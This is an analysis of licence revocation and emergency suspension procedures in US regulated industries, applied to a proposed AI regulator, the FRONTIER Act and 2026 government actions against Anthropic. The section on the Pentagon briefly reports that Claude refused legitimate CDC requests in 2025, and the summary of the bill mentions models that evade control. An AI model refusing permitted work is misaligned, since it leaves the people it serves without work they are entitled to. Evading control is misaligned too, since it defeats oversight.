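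Anyone may ask the NRC to begin revocation proceedings, and an official must either do so or explain why not. People other than the licensee can also request a hearing if an order may harm them. Under an AI statute with the same rule, a hospital that depended on a model could ask to be heard before the regulator withdrew the model.

### Broadcasting

Section 312 of the Communications Act lists the grounds on which the FCC may revoke a station's licence, including knowingly false statements to the agency and "willful or repeated" violations of its rules. The FCC must order the station to show cause why it should keep the licence, and must normally allow at least 30 days before the hearing. The Act puts the burden of proof on the FCC and expressly preserves the licensee's opportunity to comply under section 558(c).

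A broadcaster threatened with revocation of its licence gets a full hearing inside the agency, without a jury. If the agency proposes a fine instead, it holds no hearing in practice, but the broadcaster can insist on a jury trial before it pays.

The FCC may find it easier to refuse a renewal than to revoke a licence, because the applicant generally has the burden of proof in a renewal hearing. In the best-known example, RKO General, a large broadcaster, applied in 1969 to renew its licence for a Boston television station, which it kept running throughout the proceedings that followed. The FCC refused the renewal in 1980, chiefly because of misconduct by RKO and its parent company. The next year the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal, but only on the ground that RKO had not been candid with the FCC.

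### Banking

Deposit insurance works much like a licence, because an ordinary bank would struggle to keep customers without it. Under section 1818(a) of title 12, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can end a bank's insurance for unsafe practices, an unsafe condition or breaches of the law. If another agency supervises the bank, the FDIC must normally tell that agency 30 days in advance, so that the agency can try to get the problem fixed. The bank then receives the charges and at least 30 days' notice of a hearing.

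Money penalties under section 1818(i) can be very large, and for knowing violations the daily maximum depends partly on the bank's assets. If the bank doesn't request a hearing within 20 days, the penalty becomes final and no court can review it. Much of the procedure is otherwise the same, in that an administrative law judge hears the evidence and the agency's leaders decide. No jury takes part, so after *Jarkesy* the fines are again more vulnerable to legal challenge than the revocations.

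Banking law also protects customers in a way the other regimes don't. When the FDIC ends a bank's insurance, existing deposits, less any withdrawals, stay insured for six months to two years, which gives depositors time to move their money. New deposits are not insured, and the bank must tell its depositors that its insurance has ended.

### The two tracks compared

The table gives the ordinary procedure for each sanction, leaving out emergencies.

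| Sanction | Time to respond | Who decides | While the agency hears the dispute | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation: revocation | 20 days to appeal | FAA, then NTSB | Appeal holds back the order | Within 60 days; no automatic stay |
| Aviation: fine on a company | 30 days after the proposal | Transportation Department judge, then FAA; district court for large sums | Nothing due yet | Appeals court, after an in-house decision |
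| Nuclear: revocation | 20 days | Presiding officer, then the Commission | Order usually takes effect later | Within 60 days; no automatic stay |
| Nuclear: fine | 20 days to answer, then 20 to request a hearing | NRC official, then presiding officer | Nothing due yet | Appeals court; Justice Department sues to collect |
| Broadcasting: revocation | At least 30 days before the hearing | Administrative law judge, then FCC | Station stays on air | D.C. Circuit, within 30 days; no automatic stay |
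| Broadcasting: fine | Usually 30 days | FCC | Nothing due yet | Jury trial if sued; appeals court if the company pays |
| Banking: end of insurance | At least 30 days before the hearing | Administrative law judge, then FDIC board | Insurance continues | Within 30 days; no automatic stay |
| Banking: fine | 20 days to request a hearing | Administrative law judge, then the agency | Nothing due yet | Within 30 days; no automatic stay |

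In all four industries, an ordinary revocation comes only after the agency's own hearing. The licensee is in a much weaker position after that. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a pilot or airline that loses before the NTSB has 60 days to appeal to a court, but appealing doesn't stop the order from taking effect. The law firm Shackelford's *A Request to Stay an NTSB Order Must Be Timely* warns that the appeal can take more than a year, and that the pilot or airline must ask for a stay before the order's effective date. Without a stay, a company could close before it wins its appeal.

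### *Alpine*: expulsion before outside review

A court addressed that danger in a dispute between a securities firm and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that regulates brokers under the SEC's supervision. Federal law requires nearly all securities firms to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, so a firm that it expels has to stop trading.

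Alpine Securities replaced a $100 annual account fee with a $5,000 monthly one, a 600-fold increase. A FINRA panel found that the fees were unreasonable and that Alpine had misappropriated customers' property. It ordered Alpine's expulsion, restitution to customers and an end to the fees. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold, but the order against the fees stayed in force. FINRA later alleged that Alpine had violated that order more than 35,000 times, and began a faster proceeding to expel it immediately.

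Under FINRA's rules, an expulsion in an expedited proceeding would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the merits of the decision or Alpine had let the deadline for seeking review pass. The court allowed the proceeding to continue.

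The SEC could already grant a stay, but the court didn't think this was enough. Alpine would have had to apply for one and show a strong likelihood of winning, and the SEC sometimes took weeks or months to answer such requests. Even a successful request would not have decided whether the expulsion was right. FINRA's lawyer said Alpine could reopen if it won. The court replied that this "blinks reality", because a firm with no income could hardly start again months or years later.

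Lesser sanctions didn't need the same protection, because "censures can be rescinded, fines can be returned" and an order to stop doing something can be lifted. The judges thus distinguished between money and permission, as in the earlier comparison of a bond draw with a suspension.

*Alpine* was a preliminary ruling about a private body, and its constitutional basis was the rule that a private regulator must answer to the government, not due process. The ruling wouldn't directly bind a federal AI agency, which would be part of the government. The court's reasoning about irreversible harm would still help a developer asking a judge for a stay.

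The ruling would matter more if Congress left licensing to an industry body. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) describes one option in which an industry consortium certifies developers' security and can decertify them. That scheme is voluntary, so losing the certificate wouldn't close a company. If a statute required the certificate for training, the consortium would be in FINRA's position, and a government agency would probably have to review any decertification before it took effect.

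FINRA changed its rules on 2 June 2025, the day the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), expulsions are now delayed pending SEC review in ordinary disciplinary cases as well as expedited ones. Two other decisions that end a firm's membership are also delayed. A firm doesn't get the delay if it ignored the earlier steps open to it. Under the old rule for ordinary cases, an appeal to the SEC put fines on hold but not expulsions, the more severe penalty.

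### How often agencies revoke, and how long it takes

Figures on revocation are much harder to find than figures on fines. The FDIC's annual reports count involuntary terminations of insurance separately, and the number is usually zero. Troubled banks normally reach an agreement with their supervisor, merge or fail first.

For nuclear licensees, the available figures cover "escalated" enforcement, a much broader category than revocation. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* records 73 escalated actions in 2024. Only 14 included a proposed fine, and those fines totalled $188,000, or about $13,400 each. The legal maximum is $372,240 per violation per day. The low sums are partly explained by the fact that many NRC licensees are hospitals and small industrial users of radioactive material. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*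 (2026) reports 71 escalated actions in 2025, slightly above the five-year average, and describes violation notices and fines as the agency's main tools.

A low number of revocations can mean that licensees behave well because they fear losing their licences, or that they know the agency will never revoke one. It would be just as hard to tell which was true of an AI regulator with five licensees, which might go twenty years without a revocation.

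Contested cases can be very slow. FINRA charged Alpine in August 2019, and the internal appeal didn't end until 25 March 2025. Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions* reports that FINRA upheld the expulsion but cut the restitution from $2.3 million to $802,678. SEC review adds further time, more than two years in one case the D.C. Circuit cited.

The crowdfunding platform DreamFunded waited even longer. It asked the SEC in 2021 to review its expulsion, and failed to get a stay. It applied again for a stay after *Alpine* and the new FINRA rules, and Investment Executive's *SEC reverses stay decision* reports that the SEC granted it. By then the expulsion had been in force for more than four years without a final ruling from the SEC.

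Hearing deadlines help a licence holder facing revocation only if they cover revocation cases. The NRC has just overhauled its hearings on licence applications, some of which had run well beyond a year, according to Nuclear News' *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026). The final rule applies to proceedings that the agency announces from 3 December 2026, and sorts most applications into tracks with schedules of up to 18 months. But National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* notes that the tracks don't apply to enforcement, so a company fighting to keep its licence will have a less clear timetable than one applying to build a reactor.

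### What carries over to AI

A regulator of frontier AI developers would have so few licensees that it could give each of them a full hearing and an automatic stay. It could not make the argument FINRA made to the D.C. Circuit, that FINRA had more than 1,000 investigations pending and feared a rush to court.

The NTSB would be harder to copy, because a board that heard one AI case every few years would struggle to keep expert staff and would have few earlier decisions to help it judge whether a sanction was too harsh. Congress could get some of the same independence by appointing outside experts for each case or by sending the dispute to a court.

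Revocation is also a less believable threat when there are few licensees. Closing one of five developers would send its customers to the other four and might harm national interests. Mitch and colleagues, who studied seven US security regimes, seem to allow for this. Their mandatory scheme for high-risk developers relies on corrective plans, graduated penalties and suspension. They list revocation only for a separate scheme that would authorise companies to supply the federal government. A developer that lost that authorisation could still sell to everyone else.

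The harm from revocation would vary widely between companies. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Alpine had no other significant business to sustain it during review. Google could survive the loss of an AI licence on its advertising income, whereas Anthropic sells little except access to its models. If developers had to prove that revocation would ruin them to get a stay, smaller specialist companies would have a stronger claim than larger ones, even for identical breaches. An automatic stay in ordinary cases would remove the need for that proof.

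Evidence about an AI model also goes out of date faster than most evidence in these industries. A reactor or a television station changes slowly, but a developer may replace or retrain a model while lawyers are still exchanging documents about it. Test results from the old version may then be weak evidence about the new one. Facts about the company's past conduct, such as who had access to the weights or whether it told the regulator the truth, do not change when the model does. An agency would therefore do better to base a revocation on such conduct, and to restrict the particular model if the complaint is about how the model behaves.

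The chance to "achieve compliance" is harder to apply for the same reason. A developer might fix one fault by retraining the model and introduce another. The regulator would need to test the retrained model before accepting that the developer had complied, and section 558(c) sets no timetable for doing so. The FAA's 60-day appeal is attractive here, as long as the board has enough technical staff to meet the deadline.

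The banking rule would benefit customers most. If an AI regulator revoked a deployment licence because of false reports or repeated late filings, the developer could keep serving existing customers for six months but take no new ones. That would give a hospital or a software company time to test a replacement. The arrangement would make little sense if the model were helping people build weapons. It would also be risky if the breach was poor security, because continued service keeps the weights on working servers. The regulator could still allow it if a more secure company ran the servers.

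## Suspending a licence before a hearing

In an ordinary revocation, the licensee can keep operating until the agency holds a hearing, which may take months. A regulator can't wait that long if it believes a model is helping people build weapons. Section 558(c) has an exception for public safety, but the agency must still satisfy the due process clause. For more than a century, the Supreme Court has let officials act before a hearing in an emergency if a proper hearing follows.

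### When officials may act first

Chicago's health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold-storage warehouse had gone bad and demanded them for destruction. The warehouse company refused, so the city blocked deliveries to and from the warehouse. The company argued that it was entitled to a hearing before it lost the poultry. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could destroy unfit food before a hearing, and that the company could sue the officials for damages afterwards in a court that was free to reject the inspectors' opinion.

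A frontier developer could rarely recover damages for a mistaken suspension today, because the US government and its officials have broad immunity from such claims. A developer that lost $500 million this way would probably never get the money back, so the timing of its hearing matters more.

*Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981) concerned the same coal-mining law that requires reclamation bonds. The law required inspectors to stop work at once if they found a violation that endangered the public or threatened significant, imminent harm to the environment. A lower court thought these criteria too subjective. The Supreme Court upheld them, noting that an operator could request temporary relief and get a decision within five days. Some stop orders had turned out to be mistaken, but the Court said that errors occur in every regulatory programme and that the question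 was whether the procedure could correct them.

In June 1976, one of John Barchi's harness horses finished second in a New York race, and a test found a stimulant in its urine. Under state rules, the trainer was presumed responsible. Barchi denied it and passed two lie-detector tests, but officials suspended his licence for 15 days without a hearing. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the state could suspend him before a hearing because it had an expert's test result and an interest in honest racing. But the Court found the suspension unconstitutional because the law didn't guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards. Even after a hearing, the racing board could take 30 days to decide, so a trainer could serve the whole suspension before the board found it unjustified.

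*FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) dealt with how long a suspended person may have to wait for a hearing and decision. A federal grand jury indicted James Mallen, the president of a small Iowa bank, for fraud and for making false statements to the FDIC, which then suspended him from the bank. The statute gave him a hearing within 30 days of asking for one and a decision within 60 days after that. The Court unanimously held that a wait of up to 90 days was not always too long. It considered how much the delay would hurt the suspended person, why the government needed the time, and how likely it was that the first decision was wrong. The Court gave the indictment heavy weight on the last point, because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause. It also warned that an agency that had to decide quickly might lean towards protecting depositors and rule against the officer.

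A developer would have a good argument against a regulator that relied on *Mallen*, because the developer would lose far more in 90 days than a bank president does, and the regulator might have no evidence as solid as a urine test or an indictment. Evaluators can agree on a model's score in a test of biological knowledge and still disagree about whether the score means the model would help a terrorist. However, a court would probably tolerate a longer wait if an outside evaluator had reached the same conclusion as the regulator.

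### Aviation and nuclear emergency orders

The FAA can ground an airline immediately if it declares an emergency. The airline then has two separate disputes with the FAA, one about whether the matter is urgent and one about whether the charges are true. The timetable is:

1. The airline receives the order and stops flying.
2. Within 48 hours, it can ask the NTSB to review the declaration of an emergency.
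3. Within five days of that request, a judge at the NTSB rules on whether safety would probably suffer if the airline kept flying during its appeal. If the answer is no, the order goes on hold, as it would in an ordinary case.
4. Within ten days of the order, the airline must appeal against the order itself, and a hearing normally follows within 30 days.
5. The NTSB must finally decide the appeal within 60 days after the FAA tells it about the emergency.

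An airline could therefore be flying again in about a week, before anyone has decided whether it broke the rules. The judge can rule that quickly because the question is narrow and both sides argue it mainly on paper.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can make an order effective immediately if it gives its reasons. Besides demanding a hearing, the licensee can ask a presiding officer to set aside the order's immediate effect. The licensee must support the request with evidence, and the NRC's staff has five days to reply. The presiding officer then decides whether the order, including the need for immediate effect, rests on "adequate evidence" or on mere suspicion, unfounded allegations or error. Evidence is adequate if the staff has reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe the charges and think the order necessary. This standard is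 close to the probable cause police need for an arrest, and is easier to meet than a preponderance of the evidence.

If the presiding officer finds the evidence adequate, the order stays in force until a full hearing, where the staff must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. The weaker test therefore determines only who bears the risk until that hearing. The wait can be long, because the NRC's rules have no equivalent of the FAA's 60-day limit and let the presiding officer postpone the hearing for good cause.

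### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal for emergency suspension of AI models is section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would apply to any developer that had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including developers too small to be subject to most of the bill's other duties.

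A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the model must help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

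The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice beforehand, with an opportunity to cure the problem and to be heard, though the bill sets no minimum time for either. If the danger is too immediate to allow this, the Secretary must explain that in writing, serve the explanation with the order, and offer the opportunity to cure promptly afterwards. The order must describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the restriction and any corrective action that would remove the risk.

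| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| By day 10 | The developer may ask for a hearing |
| Within 30 days of the request | The Secretary holds the hearing and decides |
| Day 45 at the latest | The provisional order lapses |
| Next 90 days | A final order applies, if the Secretary has issued one in time |
| Further periods of up to 90 days | The Secretary may renew the final order after a new finding |

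The Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is still in force, and only after deciding any hearing the developer requested. The government therefore has a strong reason to keep to the timetable, since missing the deadline would mean losing the order. A provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision, so a developer that requests a hearing on the day it receives the order is under it for at most 37 days instead of 45. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different.

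At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it. The bill makes no exception for classified information. If the finding relied on intelligence about a foreign group using the model, the Secretary would have to share that intelligence with the developer or support the order without it.

No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. Once there is a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days. The order stays in force during the suit unless the court suspends it, and the court may set it aside only if it is arbitrary or unlawful. If a provisional order lapsed after 45 days with no final order, the developer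 might never get a court to rule on whether it had been lawful. Under *Barchi* and *Mallen*, a prompt hearing inside the department may satisfy due process, but a developer with no prospect of damages would have a strong argument that someone outside the department should eventually review the order.

Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a floor vote possible in December. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*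 (2026). The bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it by then. The incoming Democratic majorities may revive it, though AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that could hinder the industry. The July text remains the fullest version of section 8.

### Other federal powers

Section 8 would be the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A restriction imposed on that ground in any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it.

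Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, gives a good reason for such a clause. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that the June export-control order against Anthropic came with no published reasoning and no proper route of appeal. He opposes an approval system like the one for medicines, but thinks even that would be better than improvised restrictions, because officials would have to decide on technical grounds and explain their decisions.

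The clause covers only action taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which leaves a large gap. An official could still use export controls by saying that a model threatened national security over the next two years, or that foreigners shouldn't have access to it. The developer would then have to prove that the stated reason wasn't the real one.

### Fines for ignoring an order

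Anyone who broke an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A wilful violation would also be a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Under the bill's ordinary penalties, a developer could owe up to $1 million a day for failing to publish its safety framework, report an incident or hire an outside auditor, and $10,000 a day for failing to register. The government would have to sue for all of these civil penalties, which avoids the problem in *Jarkesy*.

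Even the larger fine might not make a developer obey a suspension. In the earlier illustration, a suspension cost the developer $20 million a day. Over 45 days, complying would cost it $900 million, while continuing to operate would cost $450 million in fines if the court counted one violation a day. The prison terms are a better deterrent, as is the Attorney General's power to get an injunction without proving irreparable harm.

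A court hearing a penalty case could not reconsider whether a final order was valid. The Supreme Court accepted a similar rule in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), in which a man on trial for selling beef above the wartime price limit could not argue that the limit was invalid. Congress had given sellers a separate procedure for challenging it. A developer would also have a separate procedure for challenging a final order, but it could not yet challenge the merits of a provisional order in any court, even though it could owe $10 million a day for disobeying one.

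### What a hearing can settle in 45 days

The developer has at most 30 days between asking for a hearing and getting the decision, which may be enough to resolve a dispute about a safeguard. For example, if the Secretary says that a particular trick gets the model to write working malware, both sides can retest it in an afternoon, and the developer can show whether its fix works.

A dispute about what the model enables people to do would take longer to resolve. To find out whether it helps novices make a pathogen, researchers would have to recruit participants, give only some of them the model, and compare how the two groups perform in a laboratory. That takes months, so the hearing would have to rely on written tests and expert opinion. The hearing could settle whether the Secretary had good reason to worry, which is all the "adequate evidence" standard requires, but not whether the model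 was dangerous.

The NRC uses the same standard only until its full hearing. A final order under the FRONTIER Act requires a written finding from the Secretary, but no further, full hearing at which the government must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence. A 45-day suspension on reasonable suspicion is easy to defend under *Barchi*, but a suspension becomes harder to defend as months pass without the government having to prove its case.

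The Secretary who issued the order also decides the case, since the Secretary chooses the hearing officer. The Constitution usually allows this. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a medical board investigate a doctor and then hold the hearing on suspending his licence. But a Secretary who has publicly announced an imminent catastrophe will find it harder to admit a mistake than a judge at the NTSB would.

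If the department has published methods for assessing models, the bill requires the Secretary to apply them in a written assessment before making the finding for a final order. This duty doesn't apply if no methods have been published, which gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but does not need that official's agreement. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists the Under Secretary's many other duties, which include licensing auditors, writing regulations and reviewing every incident report. If the office were short of staff, it might have little advice ready in an emergency.

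An auditor's referral could partly fill the role that the indictment played in *Mallen*. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" as their auditor, and it would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could act without a referral, but an order that followed one would be easier to defend in court.

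### Renewals

The bill does not limit the number of renewals. A provisional order, a final order and three renewals could keep a model off the market for 405 days, by which time competitors would probably have replaced their own models at least once. An order also covers modified versions of the model and, unless the order says otherwise, later models trained "in substantial part" on the model's outputs. Developers often use one model to generate training data for the next, so an order against one model could also stop its successor. For a company with one main line of models, stopping both would be very close to revoking its licence.

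Each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at the time. The Secretary must tell Congress within three days and publish the renewal, with redactions where necessary. The developer can apply for release from the order at any point and must get an answer within 14 days. It can also challenge every renewal in court, but the bill sets no deadline for the ruling, so a 90-day order could expire before the court decides whether it was lawful. Even after the order expires, courts can decide a dispute that keeps recurring and ending too soon for review, but by then the developer may have lost most of what it was trying to protect.

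The safeguards would probably stop a Secretary who had forgotten about an order or had no evidence for it. They would do less to stop one who honestly believed the danger was continuing and relied on the same ambiguous test results at each renewal. Allowing only one renewal, then requiring a full hearing decided on a preponderance of the evidence, would deal with that case.

The cost of a long suspension also depends on how much the order stops. If a complete shutdown costs the developer $20 million a day, the first 45 days cost $900 million, which is worthwhile only if they cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster by more than 9 percentage points. For a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage, the bill's threshold, the cut would have to exceed 90 points. These sums ignore deaths and customers' losses, but they show how strong the case for a complete shutdown must be. The bill lets the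 Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or channels instead. If blocking biology questions cost the developer $1 million a day, 45 days of it would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of the $10 billion disaster by more than 0.45 points.

### Risks that develop slowly

Critics say the power comes too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill and developed its auditing model, wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". *Congress moves at tech pace the FRONTIER Act*, another LessWrong post, points out that developers must report incidents in which nobody was hurt, such as unauthorised access to a model's weights, but that the government can act only on large events.

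The wording may be broader than the critics assume. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this covers a risk that exists now even if the disaster itself is years away. A model that could help with a weapon at some point in the next three years might already present such a risk. The developer would answer that "imminent" must narrow the definition, since almost any risk worth regulating is present in that sense. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, only repeats the definition. Congress should clarify it, because the literal reading would allow a licence to be suspended before a court has ruled, even when the evidence might support only a long-term worry.

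On the narrower reading, the government would still have some ways to deal with slower dangers. The developer whose contractor had access to its weights would have to report the access within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it was unauthorised. A large developer must also comply with its published safety framework, which has to cover the security of its weights. If it didn't, the Attorney General could sue for daily fines and an injunction, so a judge could order better security without anyone finding that a catastrophe was imminent.

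The bill is weaker on the auditor's recommendations. A very large developer must explain within 14 days what it has done or plans to do about them, but section 5 doesn't expressly require it to carry them out. A developer could reply that it disagreed and planned to do nothing. Unless the developer had also broken its own framework, the government might have no remedy until the danger became imminent.

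The AI Kill Switch Act, a rival House bill, would let the government act on past incidents instead of a forecast. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that companies would have 15 days to tell the Department of Homeland Security about a covered incident, and the department could then order them to slow or shut down the system. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. An incident is easier to prove than a forecast, but the bill would cover only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which began during an internal OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so the Secretary could have acted in that case if the danger met that Act's threshold.

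## Two government actions against Anthropic in 2026

Without a licensing statute, officials who want to stop an AI developer have to use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. In 2026 the federal government did this twice to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both times without first giving it a hearing. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, used its power over military suppliers to shut the company out of defence work. The Commerce Department then used export controls, and two of Anthropic's newest models came off the market.

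### How the Pentagon acted

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic kept the two restrictions because it didn't think Claude could be used safely for either purpose.

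On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then posted an order forbidding any company that did business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

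The formal letters reached Anthropic on 4 March and took effect immediately. They designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The government normally gives a contractor notice and a chance to object before barring it from federal work. Section 3252 omits those steps, probably because Congress was thinking of foreign saboteurs. The Pentagon had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk.

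Emil Michael, an Under Secretary who had led the contract talks, set out the government's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He argued that a language model is a black box, so its maker could corrupt it or add hidden restrictions without the Pentagon noticing. He thought Anthropic might do this because it had insisted on its own terms, become hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

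The government's lawyer developed the argument at a July hearing, which Parloff (2026) reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The lawyer said that a buyer can take a rifle apart to check it but can't do the same with a frontier model, and that each update might contain a new restriction. He cited a 2025 episode in which Claude had refused legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

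The government is right that a military buyer can't find every restriction in a model by inspection, and a model that refused an order in combat could get people killed. But Anthropic's lawyer replied, correctly, that the same is true of every frontier developer's models. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Anthropic differed from its competitors mainly in having refused the Pentagon's terms and said so publicly.

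### Judge Lin's due process ruling

Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and had probably misused section 3252. Her due process ruling was a separate ground for the injunction and didn't depend on the government's motives.

Judge Lin relied on Anthropic's liberty interest in pursuing its trade. Anthropic had no licence to lose, and she didn't decide whether it had a property interest in its government business. Harm to a company's reputation doesn't establish a liberty interest unless the government also tangibly changes the company's legal position. The label of potential saboteur harmed Anthropic's reputation, and the ban on federal work changed its legal position. Judge Lin compared the case to *Old Dominion Dairy Products v. Secretary of Defense*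 (1980), in which the D.C. Circuit protected a dairy company that had lost its government contracts after an official decided it "lacked integrity".

The government argued that Anthropic had not been shut out of its profession because it still had plenty of private customers. Judge Lin answered that an exclusion need not be total if it seriously damages a company's ability to win contracts in its field. A developer whose licence the agency could revoke at will might therefore still claim a hearing if the agency publicly called the developer dangerous or dishonest while revoking the licence.

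Judge Lin then applied the *Mathews* factors. Anthropic's interest was large, but so was the government's interest in national security, so she concentrated on the procedure the government had used. In his memorandum, Michael mainly feared that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude after delivering it. Anthropic first saw the memorandum when the government filed it in court. The company then gave sworn evidence that it has no access to models running on the military's closed networks, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. An earlier exchange of letters might have removed the main ground for the designation before the designation did any damage.

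The government argued that it could act first and hear Anthropic later. Judge Lin accepted that this is lawful in a real emergency, such as when suspected terrorists might move their money before the Treasury can freeze it. But she held that officials can't establish urgency just by mentioning national security. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for more than a year and was allowing six months to remove Claude. Hegseth had also threatened, days earlier, to treat the company as essential to national security.

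Hegseth's ultimatum did not count as adequate notice either. Anthropic knew what the Pentagon wanted and what would happen if it refused, but not why officials thought it might sabotage its own software. A regulator that warns a developer of a suspension would likewise have to state the factual grounds.

Three of Anthropic's deals, together worth more than $180 million, had collapsed within weeks of the announcements. The government did not dispute that Anthropic could not recover such losses from it, which made an injunction more important. Judge Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and required Anthropic to post a $100 bond for the injunction.

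Judge Lin confirmed most of this in a final ruling on 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By then the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it relied mainly on its loss of trust in the company. She held that the Fifth Amendment had required a hearing before the government acted. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), she wrote that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding of its technology. She also ruled for the company on a claim under section 558 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim and some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing.

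### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had to challenge the section 4713 designation directly in the D.C. Circuit, which refused a stay on 8 April. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reported that the judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But they described it as a "relatively contained risk" of financial harm to one company and were unwilling to manage the Pentagon's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

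On 25 September the court upheld the designation by 2 to 1. Section 3252 requires a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, whereas section 4713 covers a risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Katsas, for the majority, held that training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" should mean something hostile or deceptive, as the words around it do.

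The majority also held that a hearing after the exclusion was enough because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Section 4713 ordinarily requires the agency to notify a supplier and give it 30 days to respond, but the agency can exclude the supplier first if its head finds an urgent national security interest, as Hegseth had done.

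The D.C. Circuit had some reason to defer, because military operations were under way and judges know less than the Pentagon about the harm a failed system could cause. But the timetable supports Judge Lin's view of the urgency. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, so it could have begun the removal immediately, spent the first 30 days considering Anthropic's reply, and finished on the same date. It could also have stopped buying from the company without a formal designation.

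The majority also doubted that the designation had damaged Anthropic's reputation, because the company's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion. The valuation would be relevant to a claim that the designation threatened to destroy the company, but it is weak evidence of whether Michael's facts were right, which an earlier hearing would have tested.

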